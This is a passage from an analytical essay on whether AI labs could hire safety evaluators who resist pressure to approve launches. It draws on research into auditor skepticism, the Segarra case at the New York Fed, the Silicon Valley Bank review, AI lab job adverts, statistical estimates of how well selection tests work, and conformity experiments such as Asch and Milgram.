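Self-determination is the part of Hurtt's scale most relevant to social pressure. Karahan and Kaygusuzoğlu (2021), in *Explanatory Factor Analysis on Hurtt's Professional Scepticism Scale*, call it autonomy and describe auditors who have it as hard to sway and determined to keep looking until they are personally satisfied. But only six of the 30 statements measure it. Someone who gave the least independent answer to those six and the most skeptical answer to the other 24 would score 150 (24 × 6 + 6 × 1), above the average of about 135 in published studies. A lab that hired on the total score could therefore choose someone who is curious, confident and careful but easily swayed.

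Khan and Oczkowski (2021), in *The link between trait and state professional skepticism*, report that the scale has an average Cronbach's alpha of about 0.85, a measure of how closely people's answers to different statements agree with each other on a single occasion. It doesn't show whether the same people score high a year later, or whether high scorers make better auditors.

### Do high scorers audit differently?

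Some early results were promising. In a 2008 study by Hurtt and her colleagues, summarised by Quadackers, auditors with higher scores found more contradictions in a set of working papers but fewer mechanical errors. In another study, internal auditors with higher scores wanted to search for more evidence when they saw signs of fraud. Training in fraud detection narrowed the gap between high and low scorers.

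Khan and Oczkowski pooled 72 correlations from 14 studies that compared auditors' or students' skepticism as a trait with their judgements and actions. The average correlation was 0.14, or 0.11 with more weight on the more precise estimates. Correcting for noise in the questionnaires raised these averages by less than 0.02. With correlations this small, choosing people by their skepticism scores would barely improve on choosing them at random.

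Even these figures may be too high, because the less precise estimates tended to be larger, which happens when researchers leave weak results unpublished. Correcting for this lowered the correlation to 0.03, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. However, the evidence of publication bias disappeared when Khan and Oczkowski accounted for differences in study design, so the size of the correction is uncertain.

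Some of the pooled studies measured things other than whether auditors question doubtful figures. Cohen and colleagues asked auditors how much support they felt from the partners who run their firms, and other studies asked about the ethics of business decisions or students' attitudes to the profession. The pooled correlation is therefore a poor estimate of how well the scale predicts whether an auditor will challenge a client, although nobody has produced a much better one.

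Quadackers's own experiment more closely resembled audit work. He gave 376 auditors from the four largest firms in the Netherlands the accounts of an invented company whose profit margin had risen from 32.7% to 36.0%. Its finance chief attributed the increase to selling more medical instruments, its most profitable product. At the current year's margins, that shift would account for only about 1.9 of the 3.3 percentage points, so an auditor who did this calculation had a reason to look further. The auditors judged how likely the explanation was, suggested others, estimated the chance of fraud, and said how many hours they would spend testing the sales figures.

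Each auditor also completed two of four questionnaires. A general measure of trust in other people predicted their judgements about the case better than Hurtt's scale did, and less trusting auditors were generally more skeptical. But total trust scores did not predict how many hours they planned to budget for extra tests. Partners were the most trusting group but still made the most skeptical judgements, perhaps because they had more often seen clients' explanations turn out to be wrong.

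Hiring distrustful people could also backfire. According to Khan and Oczkowski's summary, a survey of 176 American auditors by Cohen and colleagues found that more distrustful auditors felt less supported by partners, which in turn was linked to a stronger intention to leave. Auditors who scored high on Hurtt's scale showed the opposite pattern. Distrustful people may see less support wherever they work, but they would still be more likely to leave.

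In the most relevant study, Knechel and colleagues compared the Hurtt skepticism scores of about 1,900 lead auditors in Sweden with their pay and the audit opinions they had signed. According to Khan and Oczkowski's summary, more skeptical auditors outside the four largest firms issued more reports with reservations about a client's accounts. In the four largest firms, skepticism wasn't linked to reservations, but more skeptical auditors earned more. This difference may arise because large firms have different clients, or procedures that leave less room for personality. Reservations can be mistaken, so the result outside the four largest firms doesn't show that more skeptical auditors were right more often.

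Many researchers now doubt that a trait can be understood apart from the job. *Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in Mindset and Attitude Theory* (Nolder and Kadous, 2018) argues that treating skepticism as a trait can miss features of auditors' work environment. *Using Field-Based Evidence to Understand the Antecedents to Auditors' Skeptical Actions* (Hardies, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) compared the influence of traits and environment by asking more than 600 auditors at six firms about one of their own audits. Trait skepticism was among the most important predictors of skeptical actions, along with the firm's professional orientation and how accountable the auditor felt. Social norms had the strongest influence on whether auditors intended to be skeptical. However, both the trait and the actions were self-reported.

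### The penalty for an unfounded suspicion

Suppose two junior auditors notice the same odd figure for unsold stock, and each spends two extra days checking it. One finds that the company has overstated its stock by millions. The other finds that the company moved goods between warehouses and the figure is correct. Both made the same sensible decision on the same evidence, so their managers should rate that decision equally.

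*Research Insights Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I Incentives and Time*, from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), describes experiments by Brazel and colleagues in which managers rewarded skeptical staff who found a misstatement but rated them significantly lower when there turned out to be an innocent explanation. Managers gave the lower ratings even if the staff member had kept them informed throughout, and even if they had approved the extra work. IFAC calls this the *outcome effect*.

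Part of the reason may be that extra tests usually take an audit over budget. *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, a 2019 replication, found the same penalty and found that a remedy aimed at the cost overruns did not work.

The penalty falls hardest on people who do the job well, because most reasonable suspicions turn out to be unfounded. In the earlier example of 100 proposed releases, a manager who judged objections by outcome would hold about 70% of evaluator A's objections against her, even though she is discerning. A colleague who never objected would have no false alarms, and would get into trouble only if a dangerous model did visible harm.

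An AI evaluator might do even worse than A's record suggests. When an auditor finds a misstatement, she can point to the wrong number. But if an evaluator delays a model and engineers fix the problem, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so some of the evaluator's correct objections will look like needless delays.

A skeptical recruit in such a firm has good reason to change. She may learn to pursue only suspicions she is almost sure of, and then the firm loses the behaviour it hired her for. If she doesn't, she will get poor ratings and may leave. A firm could therefore hire skeptical graduates every year and still have few skeptical managers. No study has followed recruits long enough to measure this, but Khan and Oczkowski found a somewhat stronger link between trait and behaviour in students than in practising auditors, as one would expect if the job gradually taught people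 to hold back. The difference was not statistically reliable under their strictest test.

*Encouraging Skepticism in Auditors* (Shipman, 2021) describes three experiments by Joseph Brazel, Justin Leiby and Tammie Schaefer in which rewarding auditors for sensible suspicions that proved unfounded could make them less skeptical on their next task, even when there were warning signs. The auditors seem to have treated the reward as an unexpected gain and become cautious about losing it. Further analysis suggested that rewards might increase skepticism if auditors could rely on getting them. An occasional bonus for a brave objection may therefore be worse than no bonus, because staff learn from it that such rewards are unusual.

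### The New York Fed asks what went wrong

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, or New York Fed, is the part of the US central bank that supervises many of the country's largest banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, hired David Beim to find out why its supervisors had not done more to prevent the 2008 financial crisis. Beim was a former banker who taught at Columbia Business School.

Beim had already advised the New York Fed in 1997 to learn more about the banks' businesses and monitor them continuously instead of examining them once at the end of the year, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014). Continuous monitoring gives examiners more information, but it also means they deal with the same bankers week after week.

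This time, Beim could ask anyone anything. His team expected the report to stay confidential, which he said made them bolder. Their 27-page report described a culture of groupthink, in which managers sought consensus and layers of review weakened examiners' findings. Staff were afraid to contradict their superiors or make a mistake. Some interviewees thought supervisors had been too deferential to the banks, and so had looked for problems and followed them up less forcefully.

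The team advised the New York Fed to look for expert examiners who would think unconventionally and ask difficult questions, even at the risk of hiring some disruptive personalities. It also wanted managers to rate staff each year on their willingness to speak up and to contradict the manager doing the rating, with senior people setting the example. The advice therefore covered both whom the organisation hired and what it rewarded. The second part addressed the same problem that the outcome effect creates in auditing.

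### Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs

In 2011 the New York Fed was reorganising its supervision and recruiting specialists in particular kinds of risk. One of them was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had worked on compliance at several banks. That autumn she joined the team supervising Goldman Sachs, where she examined whether the bank followed the Fed's guidance on legal compliance.

Segarra soon began secretly recording meetings, and eventually had about 46 hours of audio. In one recording from early 2012, Michael Silva, who led the team at Goldman, discussed a deal with the Spanish bank Santander that he considered legal but shady. He told colleagues that he wanted to challenge Goldman over it, but when he met the Goldman staff he had to work with, he raised the point only mildly. One of his colleagues said afterwards that they should not discourage Goldman from disclosing such things.

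Segarra's supervisor told her that he did not question her knowledge, but that some people thought she had sharp elbows. That spring she concluded that Goldman had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. Silva thought Goldman did have a policy, even if a flawed one, and he and another manager pressed her to change her conclusion. She refused. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, when she had been in the job for about seven months. By her account, her managers had lost confidence that she could avoid substituting her own judgement for everyone else's.

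Segarra sued in October 2013, claiming that the New York Fed had punished her for her finding. A federal judge dismissed the case in April 2014, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 2015. The courts held that the law she relied on protects employees who report possible violations of a law or regulation, and that the Fed's guidance was neither. They did not decide whether she was right about Goldman or why she lost her job.

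ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* released the recordings in September 2014. The New York Fed replied that it had dismissed Segarra entirely because of her performance, not because she had raised concerns about a bank, and it rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision. Goldman said it had long taken a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest.

Two months later, Dudley and Beim both testified before a Senate subcommittee (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 113-570*). The chairman said in his opening statement that troubling reports suggested it was "back to business as usual" at the New York Fed. Dudley defended his staff and described a supervisor as more like a fire warden than a police officer on the beat. Beim has remained critical of the New York Fed, accusing it of discouraging independent thinking and saying that employees who spoke out were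 "frequently hammered down" (Central Banking, *New York Fed consultant slams bank's 'intensely deferential' regulatory culture*).

The record fits the view that Segarra was the independent examiner Beim had asked for and that the organisation rejected such people, but it also fits the New York Fed's account of her dismissal. An examiner can be right about a policy and still do other parts of the job badly, and the recordings can't show whether she was independent or merely stubborn.

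The New York Fed hired her for her expertise in compliance, and no public evidence suggests that it measured how she responded to pressure, so her hiring was not a test of selecting for independence. Other specialists joined at about the same time, and without their records nobody can tell whether her experience was typical.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the wait for more evidence

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, collapsed in March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. It had invested heavily in bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. The San Francisco Fed, another of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, supervised it. In April 2023, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of what had gone wrong.

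Barr blamed the bank's managers and directors first. He also concluded that supervisors had been slow to understand how vulnerable the bank was, and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they found. When it failed, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors decided in 2022 to take an informal enforcement action over its risk management, but they spent more than seven months preparing it and had not finished when the bank collapsed.

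The review described supervisors who kept gathering evidence in a consensus-driven environment. Staff told the reviewers that in the preceding years they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before reaching a conclusion, though no written policy required this. Barr wrote that the Federal Reserve needed a culture that empowered supervisors to act despite uncertainty.

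Some of this repeats what Beim had heard in New York 14 years earlier from different people supervising different banks, which makes it less likely that a few timid individuals caused the trouble. But the Federal Reserve was judging itself in this review, and examiners who had failed to stop a collapse had reason to blame the pressure they were under. Barr's predecessor, Randal Quarles, disputed that the culture had changed in this way. Congress and the Federal Reserve had also loosened the rules for banks of this size, so bolder examiners would have had less to enforce.

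The gap between finding a problem and acting on it matters for hiring. A test like Quadackers's case would have shown whether the San Francisco examiners could see a weakness in a bank's figures, as many evidently could, but not whether they would escalate a finding while colleagues were still asking for more proof. An evaluator can repeat her 40 test runs in a day or two, but the supervisors spent months seeking certainty, and the bank kept its risks while they waited.

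### What neither profession tested

Auditing and bank supervision failed in different ways. Auditors have a measure of the trait and hundreds of scores, but the scores predict behaviour poorly and the daily ratings discourage that behaviour. The New York Fed had detailed advice about whom to hire and how to rate them, but it had no published measure of independence for checking whether it had followed the advice successfully.

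Neither auditors nor bank supervisors produced the comparison that would show whether selecting for independence works. An audit firm could hire half of its recruits with the help of a skepticism test and half without, then have outsiders recheck a sample of both groups' audits, but no firm seems to have published such a study. Regulators and researchers have debated whether firms should consider skepticism when hiring. Quadackers suggested using trust questionnaires to balance audit teams, but Khan and Oczkowski say that Hurtt's skepticism scale was never meant for choosing between individuals.

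The evidence shows that selection can have little effect while the people who decide on ratings and promotions punish what the test selects for. It doesn't show that selection fails. If the true correlation between the trait and behaviour is around 0.1, a firm would need a large trial to detect any benefit, but it might reasonably want even a small benefit if the test were cheap.

The comparison with AI labs is imperfect. Outside auditors and bank examiners don't work for the organisation they judge, although the audited company pays the auditor's firm. A bank examiner represents an authority that can impose penalties, whereas an evaluator inside a lab usually advises executives who can overrule her. The evaluator may also own shares that gain value from a successful launch, while ethics rules limit what examiners may own in the banks they supervise. The outside assessors whom some labs now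 admit are closer to auditors in this respect. The nearest equivalent to an evaluator inside a lab is a company's internal auditor, who examines her own employer but often reports to a committee of the board.

These differences suggest that an evaluator employed by a lab has less protection than an auditor or bank examiner, so the problems in those professions could be worse for evaluators. Yet the most important pressure on auditors and examiners came from inside their own organisations. Audit managers marked down the junior who had checked the stock figure, and Segarra's managers asked her to change her finding about Goldman. An evaluator is in the same position, because the person who receives her unwelcome finding may also write her next performance review.

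## What would an AI lab gain from such selection, and could it check the result?

A lab with plenty of qualified applicants could use a test of modest validity to increase the share of its evaluators who dissent when it matters, say from 20% to about 31%. It would gain less if few applicants had the technical skill. To check whether the test worked, the lab would have to observe nearly 200 evaluators under real pressure. It also has commercial reasons not to want the people such a test would select.

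### What the labs say they look for

AI labs say much more about cooperation than about disagreement in their public adverts for oversight roles. The clearest exception is Anthropic's *Research Operations, External Artifacts*, an advert for someone to manage the reports that explain why the company thinks a model is safe to deploy. The job includes "pushing back when a safety argument doesn't hold together", while working to hard deadlines and without authority over the researchers. But Anthropic lists this as a duty rather than a qualification, and doesn't explain in the advert how it would find out whether an applicant can do it.

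Two other adverts come fairly close. Anthropic advertised for a *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)* to test models for dangerous abilities, and sought people who "challenge assumptions with curiosity". OpenAI's *Safety Transparency Editor, Safety Systems* edits the safety reports on new models and should have "the confidence to use your voice and judgment while remaining humble".

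Most of the wording in these hiring materials concerns getting along with people. In January 2026, Anthropic advertised for a *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy* to carry out its rules on catastrophic risk. It wanted someone "humble, genuinely collaborative, and a strong team player" who would enjoy balancing the reduction of those risks against staying at the frontier of AI development. OpenAI's *Interview guide* lists collaboration, communication, openness to feedback and agreement with the company's mission and values.

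OpenAI's December 2025 job advert, *Head of Preparedness*, offered $555,000 a year plus shares to the person who would lead its work on severe risks. OpenAI wanted someone comfortable making high-stakes judgements under uncertainty who could "align diverse stakeholders around safety decisions". That could mean persuading executives to delay a launch or a worried team to accept one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that it would be "a stressful job", according to Fortune (2025).

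Google DeepMind advertised for a researcher to help judge whether a model's safeguards are adequate and represent the risk assessment team when the company decides on launches. The advert, *Research Scientist, FSF Risk Modeling and Governance, DeepMind*, lists research experience, communication and project management among the qualifications, but nothing on independence. A 2025 advert from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the labs' models, listed twelve required areas of skill and experience. These included interpersonal skills and learning through coaching, but not dissent. In *Misuse Red Team*, the institute promises researchers freedom from "product pressure", which removes one source of pressure instead of selecting people who can resist it.

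A search of these four employers' adverts and hiring guides found no validated test of resistance to social pressure, though they may use one privately. The friendly wording doesn't show that they reject dissenters, since a humble person may find it easier to admit a mistake and be less tempted to disagree for show. But agreeable people yielded to pressure more in several experiments, so an employer who selects strongly for teamwork could unintentionally hire evaluators who are less independent.

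### Anthropic's culture interview

Anthropic screens candidates for something related in a "culture interview", which an employee holds with everyone who gets far enough in the hiring process. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said that Anthropic suggests questions to interviewers but does not fully script them.

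The stock interview question concerns a pressure that evaluators face, but it asks candidates to predict their own reaction to an imagined event. The admirable answer is obvious, and candidates can rehearse it. Bloomberg reported that applicants spend an average of $4,600 on private coaching, and The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews* reports that current OpenAI and Anthropic employees anonymously provide some of it.

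One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, that they had honestly told an interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero. "The interviewer didn't seem to like that answer", the candidate added. Evaluators have to tell people with power over them things those people don't want to hear, so if interviewers mark such answers down, they penalise candidates for something the job requires. The candidate did not report how the interviewer scored the answer.

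Interviewers also ask about a moral quandary the candidate has faced. This is probably more useful, because they can ask what the candidate did and press for details. But if each interviewer words the questions differently, candidates are harder to compare. In Bain Capital Ventures' *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei on How To Maintain Your Startup’s Culture in Hypergrowth* (2024), Amodei, Anthropic's president, advised companies to decide which qualities they value and assess them as objectively as possible. Anthropic does not appear to have published a comparison of interview ratings with later conduct.

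The Bloomberg reporter said that Anthropic wants people who think differently and push back, but also has "a very defined sense of their own culture" and looks for people who fit it. These aims can conflict. Suppose Anthropic hires only people who already believe that it should build powerful AI before less careful rivals do. A new evaluator may then take the agreement of nearly all her colleagues as evidence that this belief is right, although the hiring process produced much of that agreement.

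### How many more dissenters a test would find

Suppose 20% of technically qualified applicants would dissent when it matters. Nobody knows the real figure. The table shows what share of hires would dissent if the lab chose them by test score.

| Predictive validity of the test | Lab hires the top 10% | Lab hires the top half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 24% |
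| 0.3 | 37% | 27% |
| 0.4 | 44% | 29% |

The calculation assumes that test scores and the tendency to dissent both follow bell curves and are linearly related, and that people dissent if their tendency is above a certain threshold. If 20% of applicants are above the threshold, it is 0.84 standard deviations above the applicant average. The top 10% on the test have an average score 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. With a validity of 0.2, their average tendency to dissent is 0.2 × 1.75 = 0.35 standard deviations above that of all applicants. The threshold is therefore 0.84 − 0.35 = 0.49 standard deviations above their own group's average, and about 31% of them exceed it.

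The assumptions matter most at the top of the scale. A test might identify very timid people but fail to distinguish moderately independent people from extremely independent ones. Hiring the top 10% would then achieve less than the table suggests, and the lab would do nearly as well by rejecting the lowest scorers and choosing among the rest on other grounds.

The row for 0.1 is the most realistic for a personality questionnaire, given how much applicants exaggerate. A good simulation might reach 0.2 or 0.3, but that is a guess, because nobody has measured it. Even at 0.3, 63% of the people hired would stay silent when speaking up mattered.

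Even a small gain may be worth the effort. The simulation described earlier takes five hours and three assessors, so testing 50 qualified finalists would take 750 hours of assessors' time. If the lab hired five of them and the validity was 0.2, it would get, on average, about half a dissenter more than by choosing at random. That is roughly 1,400 hours per additional dissenter, or eight months of one person's work. The testing would be worth the time if the additional dissenter stopped one dangerous release. If the validity was zero, the lab would spend the 750 hours and do no better than choosing at random.

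### When few applicants have the skill

Assuming the lab can hire the top 10% is optimistic for such specialised work. Suppose 50 people apply for five jobs, but only ten can read test records well enough to do the job. The lab would then have to hire half of the qualified applicants. With a validity of 0.2, about 24% of those hired would be dissenters, instead of 31%. Across the five hires, the test would add about 0.2 dissenters on average. To hire only the top 10% of qualified people, the lab would need 250 applicants, if the same share qualified.

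A lab could enlarge the pool of candidates by accepting weaker technical skills, but people can't object to a problem they haven't noticed. Suppose a strong evaluator notices 80% of serious problems and reports 20% of those, or 16% of all serious problems. A bolder evaluator who notices only 50% and reports 31% of those would report 15.5% of the total, so the lab would gain nothing by choosing the bolder one.

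### Teams of evaluators

A lab may not need every evaluator to dissent. If each member of a team of five has a 20% chance of dissenting, and they act independently, the chance that at least one dissents is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If selection raises the individual chance to 31%, the team's chance rises to 84%. Selection therefore appears to help a team more than one person, by 17 percentage points rather than 11.

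But people on the same team don't act independently. They share a manager and a deadline, and each can see that the others are silent. Suppose half of all launches are relaxed and half are tense, and each member has a 35% chance of dissenting in a relaxed launch and a 5% chance in a tense one. The average is still 20%, but the chance of at least one dissenter is 88% for relaxed launches and 23% for tense ones, or 56% overall.

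If a test with a validity of 0.2 worked equally well in both situations, selecting the top 10% would raise the team's chance of having a dissenter in a tense launch from 23% to about 39%, so most tense launches would still have none. A lot of money is also likely to depend on the evaluators' silence in a tense launch.

### How many people a check would take

To check whether a test works, a lab needs about 194 people for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true correlation between test scores and dissent is 0.2. It needs about 85 if the correlation is 0.3, and about 783 if it is 0.1. Each person has to face real pressure over a real finding, because those who never do provide no evidence about whether the test works.

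Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's staff at more than 2,500 in August, and only some of them hold oversight roles. If a lab hires 20 evaluators a year, it will take almost ten years to reach 194, and by then the models, the managers and the test will all have changed. With 40 evaluators, the lab would have only about a 23% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. If it did observe exactly 0.2, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.12 to 0.48, so the result could easily come from either a useless test or an excellent one.

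The figure of 194 people also depends on the lab measuring in detail how each person handles pressure. If the lab records only whether each person dissented or kept quiet, a correlation of 0.2 will appear as about 0.14, and the lab will need about 400 people.

Using the test to hire makes it even harder to check. If the lab takes only the top 10%, the narrowing of scores described earlier will shrink a correlation of 0.2 among applicants to about 0.08 among staff. Detecting that would take about 1,100 people. The lab could avoid this problem by testing all applicants, ignoring the scores when it hires, and later comparing the scores with how the people it hired behaved. But this would take years, during which the lab would forgo any benefit of hiring with the test.

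A lab could check the result more directly by hiring half of its evaluators with the test and half without it, then comparing the share who dissent in each group. It would need about 500 people to detect a rise from 20% to 31%.

### Ways to make checking easier

Labs could pool their data. Five labs with 40 evaluators each would have 200 between them, just enough to detect a correlation of 0.2 under good conditions. They would have to use the same test, agree on what counts as dissent, and let somebody see how their staff handled confidential safety disputes. A neutral organisation could collect the scores and records without names and publish only the combined result. Differences between the labs would still add noise, because an evaluator who speaks freely at one lab might have kept quiet at another.

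A lab could also create more occasions for dissent by planting test cases in ordinary work. Airport security systems similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. A lab might occasionally give an evaluator a set of invented test records with a known flaw, and a message from a senior colleague saying they look fine. As in the simulation, it would also need to include records without flaws.

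Testing each person with several planted cases would reduce the number of people needed. Suppose the test has a true correlation of 0.3 with how someone generally responds to pressure, and a single case has the reliability of 0.30 assumed earlier. A check would then take about 290 people with one case each, or about 120 with six each. The lab could collect six cases per person in three years by planting two a year for each person.

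Planted cases have drawbacks. Staff should know in advance that some cases are invented, even if they don't know which. An evaluator may then suspect that a genuine warning sign is another exercise, and either report it more readily or fail to take it seriously. The lab must also reveal each planted case before anyone bases a launch decision on it. Finally, a message from one colleague puts much less pressure on an evaluator than a delayed launch does.

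Private judgements like those in the simulation would be simpler to collect. Before each launch meeting, every evaluator could write down her estimate of the probability that the model is too dangerous to release, and the lab could compare this with her report. If she privately put the risk at 40% but then raised no objection, the lab should ask what changed her mind.

Such records would distinguish people who saw a problem and kept quiet from people who saw none. They would also give the lab the base rate, which it would otherwise have to guess. But an evaluator who expects her manager to read her private judgement will soften it too, so the judgement should go to someone with no influence on her pay or promotion.

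### Would a lab want these people?

A lab has commercial reasons not to hire dissenters. An evaluator who delays a launch costs her employer revenue and gives rivals time to catch up. Most of her objections will concern models that turn out to be safe. She may also be harder to manage in other disputes, or take her objections to the press if she is overruled.

The lab also bears only part of the cost of a disaster. Suppose an evaluator finds a 5% chance that a model will cause $10 billion of damage, of which the lab would pay $1 billion through lawsuits and lost customers. The expected damage is $500 million in total but only $50 million for the lab. If delaying the launch would cost the lab $100 million, launching on time would be better for the lab but worse for the public. A profit-seeking lab will therefore want less dissent than the public would want it to have, even if its executives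 judge the risk correctly.

Labs also have commercial reasons to select for this resistance. Executives need accurate information, and an evaluator who approves every model gives them none. In the earlier example, 5 of 100 proposed releases were dangerous. A model approved by the discerning evaluator had about a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, compared with 5% for one approved by someone who always says yes. Customers and regulators also have more reason to believe a safety report if its writers could have said no.

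Restraint may even attract customers. Axios reports that Anthropic lost government contracts after refusing to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology, and that its Claude app then reached first place in US app stores. It is unclear whether the refusal cost the company money overall. The company's leaders also made this decision themselves, and they can profit from a reputation for principle without wanting employees to overrule them.

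A source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. A lab whose shares have made its staff rich has a stronger reason than most employers to look for people willing to put their own shares at risk. Yet all three companies' adverts for oversight roles offered shares.

A lab might compromise by looking for people who object internally but stay quiet in public. This would suit the lab commercially, and in most disputes it would probably suit the public too, because an evaluator who explains a flaw to the launch committee can get it fixed quickly. But this preference would be dangerous in the rare case where executives knowingly release an unsafe model and only an outsider could stop them.

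A test that identifies people who resist pressure also identifies people who give in. A lab that wanted fewer delays could hire the lowest scorers, and outsiders who knew only that it used an "independence assessment" would not be able to tell. If the test had a validity of 0.2, hiring the lowest-scoring 10% would reduce the share of dissenters from 20% to about 12%.

### Who else could choose

Someone other than their future managers could select the evaluators. A committee of the lab's board could appoint senior evaluators, as many companies do with the head of internal audit. This would keep product managers out of the decision, but board members also answer to shareholders.

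An outside body could approve the hiring method and let the employer choose the people. The UK has a similar arrangement, although its purpose is fair recruitment rather than independence. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the AI Security Institute wanted to compete for specialists who often expect to start work within a week of applying. The commission, which regulates civil service hiring, let the institute appoint a small number without the usual open competition, provided it followed agreed procedures, including technical and behavioural interviews. The commission monitored how the institute used this exemption and later expanded the exemption. An AI lab could similarly let a regulator check that it was hiring high scorers, not low ones, without waiting months for permission to fill each post.

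Outsiders could also do the judging themselves. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it aims to have its risk reports reviewed by "credible, independent external parties". But a lab that chooses its own reviewers can favour agreeable ones, just as it can when it hires. A public body could instead keep a list of qualified reviewers and assign them to launches at random. It could also test the reviewers, plant cases in their work and collect results across all the labs, so it would have a better chance than any single lab of reaching 194 people.

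A public body that wanted to select such people would first have to attract them. The AI Security Institute offered most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000 in 2026, while OpenAI advertised a job as *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* at $380,000 to $500,000 plus shares. People who accept the lower salary may care less about money, which could make them more independent, but a public body that can't attract enough skilled applicants will have few to choose from.

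## Does the workplace matter more than the person hired?

The workplace probably matters more than the evaluator's personality in a single tense release decision, though lasting differences between people matter more over years of small judgements. A lab that struggles to find independent people can make dissent easier for its existing staff, and experiments suggest that even one ally helps a great deal. But allies, hotlines and legal protections only help if somebody decides to object.

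### Situationists and personality researchers

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel pointed out that personality tests rarely correlated above 0.30 with what people did in a particular situation. Psychologists who concluded that behaviour depends largely on circumstances became known as *situationists*. They could cite a 1920s study in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat. Cheating in one setting correlated only about 0.2 with cheating in another.

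Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that one act is a poor measure of a person, just as one exam question is a poor measure of what a student knows. He asked people to record their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks. Their records from one day were a poor guide to any other day, but their averages over many days were stable.

The two positions are compatible because a personality test can predict someone's average behavior better than it predicts a single decision. In the diary study of everyday wrongdoing, even a perfect test would have correlated at only about 0.55 with a single decision to intervene, but at about 0.95 with someone's average over 20 decisions. For a realistic test, with a true correlation of 0.3, averaging would raise the correlation from 0.16 to 0.28.

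The decision to release a particular model happens once, so if an evaluator fails to object to a dangerous model, it doesn't help that she would have objected to most others. But much of her influence comes earlier, when she decides whether to repeat a test that gave a strange result, ask for the raw records or let a colleague soften a sentence. She makes such choices every week, so a resistant person may determine the outcome long before the launch meeting.

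But averaging across occasions works only if they are similar. Someone who happily argues about test design may still give in when a billion-dollar launch depends on her.

Situations also affect behavior less than their reputation suggests. In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of several famous experiments on situational influence, including Milgram's, into correlations. The correlations were roughly 0.4, not far above the 0.30 between personality traits and behavior that situationists had considered unimpressive.

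The Palermo experiment measured the effects of both situation and personality. Hearing two other women object first had an effect equivalent to a correlation of about 0.55, compared with about 0.17 for students' authoritarianism. The comparison is slightly unfair to personality, because the experimenters could make the situation as strong as they liked but had to take the students' personalities as they came. An employer is in a similar position, though, because it can give every evaluator an ally but can only use a test to choose among the people who apply.

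### What one ally does

Asch changed the group's behaviour in later versions of his line experiment, which he reported in 1951 and 1955.

| What the rest of the group did | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Everyone gave the same wrong answer | 32% |
| One person always gave the right answer | 5.5% |
| One person gave the right answer at first, then joined the majority | 28.5% after the switch |
| One person gave an answer even further from the truth than the majority's | 9% |

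In his 1955 article, Asch wrote more cautiously that an ally reduced errors to about a quarter of the usual number. By either account, the ally had a far larger effect than the one-franc bonus in Bern.

The last row of the table is the strangest, because this dissenter judged the lines worse than anyone else, yet he freed most participants to say what they saw. Apparently people found it hard to disagree alone.

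Seeing others disobey had a similar effect in Milgram's research. In a standard version, 26 of 40 participants continued to the strongest shock. Only 4 of 40 went that far when two people posing as fellow participants refused to go on.

A lab could use this result at little expense by having two evaluators examine each model separately and sending both to the launch meeting. It would have to keep them from agreeing on a position beforehand, or the second opinion would add little evidence. One evaluator could also change sides during the meeting, which may leave the other almost as vulnerable to pressure as someone who never had an ally.

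Allies encourage dissent whether or not it is justified. Asch's participants could check the lines for themselves, so the extreme dissenter didn't mislead them. Ambiguous test records are harder to check, so two nervous evaluators might talk each other into a false alarm.

### Managers who invite objections

Researchers who study workplaces call speaking up with ideas or concerns *employee voice*. The meta-analysis by Chamberlin, Newton and LePine found that employees who tended to take the initiative and felt responsible for improving things spoke up more, as did those who got on well with their supervisor or worked in a supportive climate.

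Such surveys can't easily show whether the person or the workplace matters more, because the same employee often describes both. Finding it easy to speak up may lead an employee to think her manager is open to criticism.

James Detert and Ethan Burris partly dealt with this problem in a 2007 study of 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain. Employees with open managers spoke up more, even after Detert and Burris controlled for the employees' personalities and job satisfaction. Managers' behaviour had the largest effect on the best performers, so a discouraging manager may silence the people a lab most wants to hear from.

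Personality still matters in these studies. When Jeffery LePine and Linn Van Dyne observed teams in a laboratory in 2001, extraverted and conscientious people spoke up more, and agreeable and neurotic people spoke up less. But agreeable people cooperated more, so an employer who avoids hiring them may lose some cooperation.

*Psychological safety* is the shared belief that people can admit mistakes, ask questions and disagree without suffering for it. Amy Edmondson, the Harvard researcher who popularized the term, told a 2024 workshop that rigid hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative keep people from raising safety concerns, according to the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). This is an expert's opinion, but several experiments have tested whether managers can reduce such fears.

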